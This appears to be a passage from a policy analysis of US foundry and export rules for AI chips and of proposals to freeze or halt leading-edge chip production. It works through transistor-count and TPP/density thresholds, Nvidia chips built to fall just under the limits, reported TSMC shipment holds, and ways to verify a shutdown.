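At 16 nanometres, a single die can hardly exceed the limit, because a standard lithography machine prints little more than 800 square millimetres in one exposure and the limit allows about 1,200. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre processor from 2016 with HBM beside it, would pass on the transistor count of its processor die. The P100 is very slow by current standards, so letting it through matters little, but it shows that an accelerator can pass if it is old or small enough.

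At 3 nanometres, some ordinary products start to exceed the limit. The A17, with 19 billion transistors, is well under it, but Apple gives 37 billion for the M3 Pro and 92 billion for the M3 Max, both laptop processors. The M3 Max has more transistors than the H100. Apple can have both laptop chips made because it is an approved designer. A company without that approval would have to apply for a licence for an equally large laptop chip, just as it would for an accelerator.

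The transistor count therefore clears small chips, but for large ones the system relies on what the designer says about them. As transistors shrink, more ordinary chips will exceed the limit. BIS's higher limits allow for some of this growth, but transistor density nearly doubled from the H100 to the A17, while the limit rises by only a third by 2029, and only for chips without HBM.

### What the industry objected to

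The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 per cent of the US industry's revenue, sent BIS its comments in March 2025. It accepted the purpose of the controls but thought they covered many harmless products.

The association's first request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used to train AI. At the densities above, that would cover a 3-nanometre die of up to about 55 square millimetres or a 16-nanometre die of up to about 400. The association offered to exclude from the exemption any chip with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. Without that exclusion, a designer could divide a large processor into small exempt dies and join them in one package.

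The association also wanted relief for wafers that several customers share. A company testing a new design often can't justify a whole production run, so the foundry prints many customers' designs on the same wafer and sends each customer a few hundred dies. Under the January rule, every such order requires its own paperwork. The association suggested that BIS exempt these prototypes or let the foundry attest that each one has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each customer, if BIS still wanted one.

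For export control, 600 dies may be negligible. They would matter more under a freeze as strict as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which limits an undeclared group of chips to the capacity of 16 H100s. Six hundred dies with nearly 30 billion transistors each would contain as many transistors as 225 H100s. Designs that share a wafer are usually much smaller than that, and transistor count is a poor measure of speed, but an exemption for prototypes would still need to limit size as well as quantity.

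Another complaint concerned timing. If a designer has no trusted status and an outside company will package the chip, the foundry needs a statement from an approved packaging house before it can ship the wafers there. The statement has to give the transistor count of the final package. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the package doesn't exist yet, so the packaging house can only describe what it plans to build. The association wanted BIS to drop this requirement when the wafers are going to an approved house. That seems reasonable, because the packaging house is also bound by the presumption when it exports the finished product, and by then it can check the count.

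Foundries also add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the factory etch and polish the wafer evenly. The association asked BIS to leave them out of the count. BIS's formula makes this difficult because it multiplies density by area, regardless of what fills the area. To subtract the dummies, someone would have to examine the chip's layout, which the formula is meant to make unnecessary.

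The association's remaining requests were mostly administrative. It wanted an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes, and it asked BIS to treat an approved company's subsidiaries as approved. It also noted that the company that assembles the package can verify a chip's transistor count, but a company that only tests chips can't. The April 2026 extension changed only the dates.

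### What changed on 19 November 2026

The latest rule, published and in force on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. TechCrunch estimates this at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also makes two changes to what foundries must do.

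The first change gives the foundry presumption its own licence requirement. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foundry now needs a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule also applied worldwide, but it relied on a licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls from the same week. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce those controls, and it has now repealed them. Between that announcement and the new requirement, the presumption probably mattered mostly for shipments to countries where a licence was already required.

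The second change closes the two packaging routes to some designers. As the National Law Review explains, a foundry or packaging house can no longer use a low transistor count to clear a chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. These countries already needed a licence for advanced chips. The same applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government thinks smugglers are especially likely to use. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised.

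| Designer's location and parent company | Can it become a trusted designer? | Can a low transistor count clear its chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or groups A:1 and A:5 | Yes, as authorised or approved | Yes |
| China and the rest of group D:5 | No | No |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, and the five newly listed ones | Generally only through approval | No |
| Anywhere else | Only through approval | Yes |

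The table is simplified, since a designer can be based in one country and owned in another, and a few countries may be on more than one list. The National Law Review advises foundries to check both location and ownership for every customer.

Press accounts made the new controls sound broader than they are. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* said that they cover all chips from 16 nanometres down, but the presumption had already covered those nodes since January 2025. It also said that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM no longer gets the benefit of the doubt, which is true only for designers in the listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which quotes the regulation, says that the presumption still depends on transistor-count criteria and that the preamble ties the lost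 routes to country groups. A low count should therefore still be enough for a designer in Japan or Germany.

The remaining route, the transistor count, will matter more from 2027. Until the end of 2026, companies in the partner countries can be authorised without applying for approval. After that, a small European or Taiwanese designer that hasn't applied can still use the transistor count to get small chips made, but it will need trusted status or a licence for large ones.

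Israeli companies are in a harder position. Holland & Knight warns that designers with headquarters outside Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, "notably including Israel", can't be authorised and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The first approved list contained no Israeli company. A low transistor count may still clear a small Israeli chip, depending on whether the rule treats Israel as a D:4 country. Israel is a US ally with a serious chip-design industry, and its companies face these restrictions because of how BIS grouped countries, not because anyone concluded that they had tried to deceive a foundry.

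An older control also requires a licence for advanced chips and servers supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this has always covered hardware that such a company buys, even indirectly, when the hardware goes somewhere else. Companies that read the control more narrowly are supposed to report themselves. A foundry that licenses by designer therefore also has to check who is behind the designer.

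### The reported holds at TSMC

Within days, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments while it checked whether its customers complied with the rule. Tom's Hardware relayed the report and said the customers included Chinese and non-Chinese designers. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected smartphone processors, chips for autonomous driving and other consumer electronics. The source expected delays for chip developers around the world and trouble for start-ups in many Asian countries.

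TSMC has not confirmed any of this, as The Vanguard USA noted. The Vanguard USA article relied on Tom's Hardware, so the two accounts are one report that passed through several outlets. Neither gives the number of shipments TSMC held, how long it held them, or the customers' names. Neither mentions a pause at Samsung or a shipment that TSMC later released.

Still, the report is plausible. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. In those three days, a foundry would have had to check where each advanced-node customer was based and who ultimately owned it. The report's mention of Asian start-ups also fits the rule, since a young company in Singapore or Malaysia had just lost the transistor-count route and was unlikely to be on the approved list. Some of the holds may have lasted only until the paperwork was done.

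In late November, the front page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* linked to the rule and to instructions for companies seeking an exclusion from some of its licence requirements, but had no separate guidance for foundries. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change while the rule is in force.

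If the report is accurate, phone and car chips got caught in a system aimed at data-centre chips, which counts somewhat against Scher and colleagues' expectation that controls on AI chips would have little effect on other products. This happened because BIS had decided that a low transistor count would no longer be enough for designers in certain countries, and accepted that harmless chips would be delayed as a result, not because someone mistook a phone chip for an accelerator. A freeze that let all designers qualify by transistor count would avoid much of this delay, though it would also let through more of the small dies that BIS worries about.

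### Turning an export rule into a freeze

A government could adapt this system to a selective freeze with few changes. Foundries would still presume that every advanced logic chip is an AI chip. A low enough transistor count would clear small chips, and approved designers would declare the performance of each large one. The main difference is that the foundry would refuse to make a declared accelerator, which today it can make subject to the export rules.

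That difference changes what designers gain by lying. At present, Nvidia can honestly declare an accelerator and still sell it to most of the world. The designers with the strongest reason to lie are those acting for buyers the rules exclude, and BIS tries to keep those designers off its list. Under a freeze, an honest declaration would end the sale, so Nvidia, AMD and every company that designs accelerators for its own data centres would have a reason to describe a chip as something else. A company's good record under export controls is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if an honest declaration meant losing a whole product line.

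The threat of losing approved status would deter some companies more than others. Apple and Qualcomm make their money from chips that a freeze would permit, so they would risk far more than they could gain by passing off an accelerator as a laptop processor. A start-up that makes only accelerators would have no permitted business to protect. Nvidia is in between, because it would still have its gaming and car chip business to lose, but the freeze would already have eliminated most of its income.

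Approving a company also doesn't settle which of its products a foundry may make. Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon design or order both accelerators and other chips. Someone would have to approve each large product and check at least a sample of the actual chips against the declared performance. This brings back part of the technical work that licensing the designer was supposed to avoid, though only for large chips from a few dozen companies.

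The rules are also limited to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so they don't stop a factory in Arizona from delivering accelerators to a customer in Texas. They also rely on foundries needing US technology and being willing to obey US law. A global freeze would need domestic laws in every country with advanced factories, including China, where SMIC makes chips for the designers that BIS excludes.

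If China joined a freeze, that would undermine the way BIS decides which designers to trust. BIS bars Chinese companies from its approved list because their government might press them to lie to a foundry. Chinese officials could say that Washington might press Nvidia to do the same. A freeze that included both countries would need a list that both accepted, and each country would have to believe what the other's designers said about their largest chips or be allowed to inspect those chips.

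## The third position: stop leading-edge production as a whole

Stopping all leading-edge production, meaning production on nodes of 5 nanometres and below, would remove the need to decide which chips are AI accelerators. The United States and China could therefore agree to it even if they never agreed on whose chip designers to believe. Foundries make today's leading accelerators on these nodes, which brought TSMC 69 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

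Stopping all leading-edge production would avoid the problem of telling AI accelerators apart from general-purpose chips, but it would be very expensive, and most people who write about halting AI would rather not do it. Its big advantage is that a rival government could check that production had stopped.

### Three ways to stop the leading edge

The simplest way to stop leading-edge production is to close particular factories. A treaty could list them by address, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that its members had to scrap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already covers part of this process. An international technical body would oversee any factory's closure or switch to other products, and monitoring would end once the body was satisfied.

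A node limit would instead ban chip manufacturing below a certain node worldwide. Node names are only labels, so the treaty would need a physical measure such as transistor density. US foundry rules already do something like this by covering every logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever the foundry calls its node.

It's hard to know where to put the limit. If the limit closed the leading edge but allowed 7 nanometres, Nvidia could keep ordering the A100. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of them, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a policy page from a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. A limit at 16 nanometres would stop production of the A100, but also of the phone chips made at the same node. Scher and colleagues' draft contains a much milder version, which restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI-relevant chips. That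 would keep foundries near their present node without stopping any existing production.

Governments could also target the lithography machines. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines weigh 200 tons each and are the size of a school bus, so they are easy to count. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes enforcing a ban on new data-centre accelerators partly through export controls on these machines. But TSMC already owns many of them, so refusing to sell it more would only limit its growth. To stop existing lines, ASML would have to withdraw servicing or switch the machines off remotely. PauseAI reports that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

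Switching off EUV machines would also disrupt memory makers, who use them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It wouldn't stop China's SMIC, which makes 7-nanometre chips on older lithography machines and can reportedly make 5-nanometre ones, with low yields.

### Why a closed factory is easier to check

The argument for a wholesale freeze goes like this:

1. A ban on AI chips alone leaves the factories running, because they also make other chips.
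2. A running factory could be making accelerators, so someone has to check its output.
3. To do that, the checker has to read the designs, trust the designers or rely on a rough sign such as transistor count.
4. A closed factory has no output. A factory under a node limit still has some, but an inspector only has to measure how finely it prints, whatever the circuits are for.

Scher and colleagues concede much of this when they discuss their fallback, a ban on all new AI chips. Governments would still have to monitor the factories to confirm either that they made only non-AI chips or that they had shut down. The first check requires telling the two kinds of chip apart, but the second doesn't. This is a reason to prefer a shutdown only for someone who doubts that AI chips are easy to recognise. Scher and colleagues think they are easy to recognise, so they don't conclude that governments should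 prefer a shutdown.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, adds a political reason. It criticizes a recent documentary for offering viewers a choice between a government that spies on everyone and a world where terrorists can use AI to build bioweapons. The post argues that governments could avoid both if the advanced chips and their factories were gone. They might have to monitor former industry workers, but they wouldn't need mass surveillance.

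The case weakens as soon as governments make exceptions. If they let one leading-edge plant stay open to make processors for hospitals and armies, inspectors would have to confirm that it made nothing else, which brings back step 3. Pressure for exceptions would be intense, since the freeze would take away products that nobody considers dangerous.

Instead of stopping processor production, governments could halt all HBM production, or all CoWoS-type packaging, and leave phone chips alone. An inspector can recognise a stack of memory dies without reading a processor design. This approach would probably cost far less than stopping the processor lines, but it would miss accelerators that work without HBM and give designers a strong reason to build more of them.

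### How to verify a shutdown

Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready. They write that rival states could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to check "with ease" that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips, but they don't report a trial.

The size of the factories makes the claim believable. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay first posted in 2012, Gwern Branwen cites a plant that drew 55 to 65 megawatts. That is about six times the level at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre. For another plant, Intel planned to use 24,000 tons of steel reinforcement and dig out 875,000 cubic yards of earth. Knaan Harpaz writes that a modern plant draws gigawatts, which looks too high for a single factory, but the argument also holds with Branwen's lower figure.

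Electricity readings are less useful for a factory that has stopped but could start again. Its owner would probably keep the clean rooms running to protect the equipment, so power use would fall without reaching zero. An analyst abroad might struggle to tell the idle factory from one producing a small number of chips.

Inspectors could confirm whether production has stopped by sealing the machines and installing cameras. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. But inspectors need the host country's consent, as PauseAI notes, whereas satellites don't.

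A node limit is harder to verify than a closure. The factory keeps using power and receiving deliveries, so satellite images can't show much about whether it is complying. Inspectors would have to enter the factory, examine the machines and measure samples of the wafers. They wouldn't need to work out what each design does, but they would need regular access to some of the most secretive factories in the world. Barnett and colleagues rate factory inspections in general as "medium", and inspections for a node limit probably deserve the same rating.

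Secret factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hiding one would become more realistic as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because a smaller and simpler plant would be enough. They still expect such a plant to be easier to find than a hidden data centre capable of the same violation.

### Who wants a wholesale freeze?

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* is the clearest example of a paper that makes stopping leading-edge production its first choice. It proposes getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that countries could check. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price.

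*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* is vague about which factories would close. It claims that consumers could give up a decade of progress in AI hardware and lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved. Nvidia's P100, made at 16 nanometres, dates from 2016. If the post means that factories should return to that node, phone makers would have to redesign their current processors and find someone with enough old equipment to make them. A reader reasonably asked whether TSMC would have to shut entirely and what would happen to phones and laptops, but the post leaves both questions open.

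Barnett and colleagues describe a "Chip Production Moratorium" as one of five plans for restricting dangerous AI, without recommending it over the others. They define its aim as a pause in new AI computing hardware, which seems to leave out other chips. But when they explain why the moratorium is easy to verify, they require that nobody make new cutting-edge chips, which seems to include general-purpose ones. Their claim about easy verification is convincing only if the moratorium covers all cutting-edge chips.

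A January 2026 opinion piece in USA Today is similarly ambiguous, at least as the website Creati.ai reported it in *A Radical Proposal* (2026). In the report's headline, an AI professor wants to halt advanced chip manufacturing, but in its text the halt applies to advanced AI semiconductors.

Other campaigners are more clearly selective. Knaan Harpaz wants to stop accelerators bound for data-centre training clusters. If Anyone Builds It would end AI chip production and monitor the factories to make sure they made only other chips. PauseAI wants licences for using AI chips, enforced by the chips' firmware, and doesn't ask for factories to close. For Koopmanschap and Barten, halting production is the worst case.

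Older writing doesn't advocate this position either. Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* discusses whether governments could slow the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, in order to delay computer emulations of human brains. He compares chip factories to the knot of a bow tie, because many suppliers feed into them and their chips go out to every industry. Without the factories, he argues, people could make chips only by hand in small batches, and the knowledge of how to design better ones would be nearly useless. But he explicitly declines to argue that anyone should slow chip progress, and he warns that slower economic growth kills people.

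The forum post *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* targets one type of chip, which applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. It compares these chips to enriched uranium, which governments can control far more easily than knowledge of bomb physics. Tech Policy Press' *Putting speed limits on silicon chips* comes closer to a node limit, since it proposes capping the number of transistors on a chip. Its reasons are energy use, cost and competition.

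There is a short public case for dismantling leading-edge chip production first, but apparently no detailed plan for which lines would close and what would replace their ordinary products.

### Could the factories restart?

A closed factory can probably reopen fairly quickly if its owner leaves it intact. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain, but that estimate doesn't apply to Taiwan reopening factories whose machines are still in place and whose engineers still live nearby.

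Dismantling the factories would remove the need to tell AI accelerators apart from general-purpose chips. According to *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips; only the company as a team does. If so, breaking up the team might delay a restart more than closing the factories would.

It would also make the freeze very hard to undo. Barnett and colleagues think a halt should be reversible once AI is safe. Knaan Harpaz wants to lift his ban gradually, because researchers might have found much better algorithms in the meantime, and a sudden large supply of new hardware would let developers use them all at once. A gradual return requires working factories. One compromise would be to remove the lithography machines and store them under seal in another country, which would slow a restart without destroying anything.

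### Why would a country stay in?

Whoever resumed production first would be the only seller of new leading-edge chips. Unlike the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a wholesale freeze couldn't offer its members new AI chips as a reward, and it would also deprive them of new phones. The precedents are mixed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

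Knaan Harpaz replies that China has a reason to stay in a mutual freeze. By his estimate its AI chips are two to three generations behind, and a freeze would keep the gap at a size China could accept. This depends on where the limit is set. If governments closed only the lines at 5 nanometres and below, SMIC could keep its 7-nanometre lines while TSMC lost its best ones. China would gain from that, and Washington would be unlikely to sign. A limit at 16 nanometres would close both sets of lines, but China would lose its main domestic source of accelerators.

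The suppliers could also punish any country that left. A country that reopened its factories would still need ASML to service its EUV machines, and the most important suppliers are in the United States or allied countries. Barnett and colleagues suggest that someone might impose a moratorium unilaterally as a last resort, and that this possibility could push rivals to negotiate. The threat of being cut off would work much better against Taiwan or South Korea than against China, which has had to learn to do without EUV machines.

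### The chips already in use

A production freeze doesn't affect the chips that people already own. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues argued that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, and cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace there would be about five times as much by the end of 2026, so their argument is weaker than it was.

They also think that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without controls on existing chips or algorithm research. That seems too optimistic. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds a year, then in five years today's chips could do work that would now take 243 times as many. Some chips would wear out, but owners often retire chips because better ones are available, and under a freeze they would presumably run the old ones for as long as possible.

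Governments would therefore have to find the existing chips as well. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* claims that we know where the vast majority of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten give reason to doubt this. Epoch AI traced most frontier AI chips to an owner but has identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of them. It searched public sources for large sites only, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Still, a wholesale freeze would need much the same search for hidden chips as the treaty that Scher and colleagues prefer.

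## Whether performance thresholds separate AI chips from the rest

A selective freeze needs a cut-off between AI accelerators and other chips. The one most used in practice is 3A090, the US export category for advanced computing chips. BIS set its limits to decide which chips need an export licence, but a government could also use them to decide which chips a foundry may make. The limits separate flagship accelerators from phone chips well, because their performance is so different, but work less well for top gaming cards and the largest server processors. Nvidia has also repeatedly designed data-centre chips that fall just under the limits.

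### The two measures

The first measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the one that the draft treaty also uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and datasheets count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the TPPs of a chip's different kinds of processing unit and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

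Multiplying by the bit length makes chips with different number formats comparable. A chip that works on numbers half as long can usually process twice as many, so its TPP stays the same. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Datasheets often advertise twice the rate that BIS counts. Nvidia's recent accelerators can skip half the multiplications if enough of a model's numbers are zeros in the right places, which engineers call sparsity. BIS counts only the "dense" rate, measured when the chip skips nothing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of successive Nvidia accelerators, also uses the dense rate.

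The second measure relates TPP to the amount of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which in practice means roughly the 16-nanometre node and below. It excludes memory stacks and dies from older processes, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap old silicon to the package.

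BIS combines the two measures into two categories. 3A090.a is for the most capable chips and 3A090.b for a second tier.

| TPP | Outside 3A090 | In 3A090.b | In 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | At any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
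| 4,800 or more | – | – | At any density |

These limits come from the February 2025 text, and the two foundry rules of 2026 appear not to have changed them. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed only dates. Neither its summary of the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), nor the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions new limits.

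The category covers graphics processors, neural processors, vision processors, programmable logic and more, so a designer gains nothing by relabelling a chip. The only exemption is for chips that aren't meant for data centres.

### The arithmetic for one accelerator

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is a good example because it lies so close to the limits.

1. Nvidia gives its dense rate on 16-bit numbers as 312 trillion operations per second, which is 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps.
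2. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.
3. On 8-bit numbers the rate doubles to 624 trillion operations, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992.
4. The die measures 826 square millimetres and has non-planar transistors, so all of it counts. The density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

The A100 exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800 by 4 per cent and the density limit of 5.92 by 2 per cent. BIS seems to have set both limits just below the A100's values. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. Both its TPP and its density are more than three times the limit.

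### The 2022 limit and the chips that fitted under it

The first version of 3A090 covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It had no density test. The rule that created it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. Supercomputers and large AI clusters depend on fast links between chips, so link speed was a reasonable sign of a chip's purpose. Gaming cards mostly work alone and have much slower links, so BIS could exclude them without asking how they would be used.

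Nvidia had a replacement ready within about a month. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, and Nvidia said that buyers could not reprogram it to go faster. The H800 followed, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. Nvidia did not slow the arithmetic used for AI, so the H800's TPP was still 15,824. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly work around them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

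The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. In October 2023 it removed the interconnect bandwidth test and added one for performance density, the National Law Review reported. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also replaced four paragraphs of technical criteria with two, partly because companies had complained that only specialists could follow the old ones.

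### What the density test stops

With the link test removed, a TPP limit alone would have allowed another workaround. A designer could have split a large accelerator into several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sold the customer more of them.

Performance density is the same for a large chip and a small one of the same design, so a density threshold stops most attempts to avoid the controls by splitting a design into smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,956 on about 204 square millimetres. The density would still be 19.4, and all four would be in 3A090.a.

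The test can't identify AI chips with a TPP below 1,600. Dividing an H100 into ten would produce chips of about 81 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,582 each, which are outside 3A090 at any density. Ten packages would cost more than one and would waste time and power passing data between them, so few people would choose them while they can buy an H100, which they couldn't do under a freeze.

A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon than the chip needs. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside 3A090 only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. It has a TPP of 2,368 and apparently uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with many of the computing units switched off, which gives it a density of 2.9. A TPP of 2,368 is about as much as the rules allow on a die that a lithography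 machine can print in one exposure. A TPP close to 4,800 would require about 3,000 square millimetres.

Nvidia introduced two smaller chips alongside the H20. The L20 had a performance density of about 3.14, just below the 3.2 threshold, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,544, just below the 1,600 threshold.

The 2023 change cut the arithmetic performance of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell to China from that of a full H100 to 15 per cent of it. But that chip, the H20, has 96 gigabytes of HBM to the H100's 80, and its memory is faster. When a trained model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the H20 is much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

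### Nine chips against the limits

The table below applies the limits, including the data-centre exemption, to a range of chips. A false alarm is a general-purpose chip that falls into 3A090, and a miss is an AI accelerator that doesn't. Most figures come from the makers' specifications, but several die areas and the totals for the Apple and Intel chips are estimates. For Nvidia's chips, the TPP counts only the tensor cores.

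| Chip | TPP | Density | Transistors | HBM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, accelerator | 36,000 | about 22 | 208 billion | Yes | Caught |
| Nvidia H100, accelerator | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 billion | Yes | Caught |
| Nvidia H20, accelerator | 2,368 | 2.9 | about 80 billion | Yes | **Miss** |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | about 6,700 | about 8.9 | 92 billion | No | **False alarm** |
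| Apple A17 Pro, phone | about 350 | about 3 | 19 billion | No | Let through |
| Apple M3 Ultra, desktop | 1,200–1,500 | 1.2–1.5 | 184 billion | No | Let through |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480, server | 1,700–2,400 | 1.1–1.5 | Not published | Yes | Let through |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server | 4,200–6,700 | 1.8–2.9 | Not published | No | **Probable false alarm** |
| Nvidia Thor, car | about 4,100 | Probably above 5.92 | Not published | No | Let through by the exemption |

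The Apple desktop chip is the best example of why TPP is useful. It has more than twice as many transistors as the H100 but less than a tenth of the TPP, because most of its silicon is used for other functions. TPP easily separates the two chips, while the 30-billion-transistor limit that BIS uses at foundries would flag both.

The gaming card counts as a false alarm only because Nvidia sells it for games. It has about 42 per cent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so someone concerned about the total supply of AI computing might want the limits to cover it.

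The larger Intel processor is a more awkward case because it is an ordinary server chip. It has 128 cores, each with a matrix unit that can perform 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. At the base speed of 2 billion cycles a second, that makes 524 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 4,200. At 3.2 billion cycles, the highest speed for all cores together, the TPP is about 6,700. With roughly 2,300 square millimetres of silicon, the processor falls under 3A090.b at the lower speed and 3A090.a at the higher one. At 1.7 billion cycles it would fall under neither.

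Intel's classification may rest on a different figure, because BIS asks for the theoretical maximum but assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims. Chipmakers advertise operations per second for accelerators but rarely for server processors. A freeze would require someone to decide which clock speed counts, and that decision would determine whether a foundry could make one of the most common kinds of data-centre chip.

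Nvidia hasn't published Thor's die area. With a TPP of about 4,100, the die would have to be larger than about 700 square millimetres to have a performance density below 5.92, which seems unlikely for a car chip. Thor probably avoids 3A090.a only because it isn't a data-centre product.

### The exemption for chips outside data centres

When BIS dropped the link test in 2023, the limits could cover many gaming cards. BIS therefore exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. A gaming card at or above 4,800 is still in 3A090.a, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception. For the most sensitive destinations, the exporter must first notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to see whether officials object.

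Nvidia builds the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070, a gaming card from the same generation, around the same 294-square-millimetre die. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and the RTX 4070 about 1,870, so both have a density above 6 and meet the thresholds in 3A090.a. Only the L4 falls under 3A090.a, because the exemption excludes the RTX 4070, which Nvidia sells to gamers rather than data centres.

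The exemption therefore depends on what the company intends, which nobody can measure on the chip. Advertising, the type of cooling and the terms of sale can be evidence of intent. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its gaming software has prohibited most use in data centres, which suggests that some customers were using its gaming cards for other work. But when a new design arrives at a foundry, there may be no advertising to look at yet.

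This is tolerable for export control because Nvidia can sell most of its accelerators openly. Under a freeze it couldn't, and the exemption would be the obvious way around the ban. The ceiling would limit each exempt chip to about 30 per cent of an H100's performance, but buyers could combine many of them.

If a freeze dropped the exemption and used only the performance thresholds, foundries would have to refuse to make the chips for a large part of the gaming market, along with Thor. The RTX 5080, one step below Nvidia's top card, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a density of about 9.5. Even the cheaper RTX 5070 would fall under 3A090.a.

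### Would another marker work better?

The obvious alternatives are HBM, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and size. The figures below are again partly estimates. They use the definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which count all connections to DRAM, including HBM, separately from all other connections out of the package.

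| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Processor silicon (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | over 1,800 | about 1,600 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | over 900 | 814 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | over 900 | 814 |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480 | about 1,900 | over 600 | about 1,600 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 | about 130 | 750 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | about 840 | over 700 | about 2,300 |
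| Apple M3 Ultra | 819 | about 120 | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia Thor | 273 | Not published | Not published |
| Apple A17 Pro | about 50 | Very low | about 100 |

Size is the worst of these markers. The largest product in the table is an ordinary server processor, and the H100 is smaller than Apple's desktop chip.

**Link bandwidth** isn't a much better test. It separates accelerators from gaming cards, as BIS intended in 2022, but server processors also need fast connections to storage, networks and one another. A limit of 600 gigabytes per second would cover the two Intel processors but not the H800.

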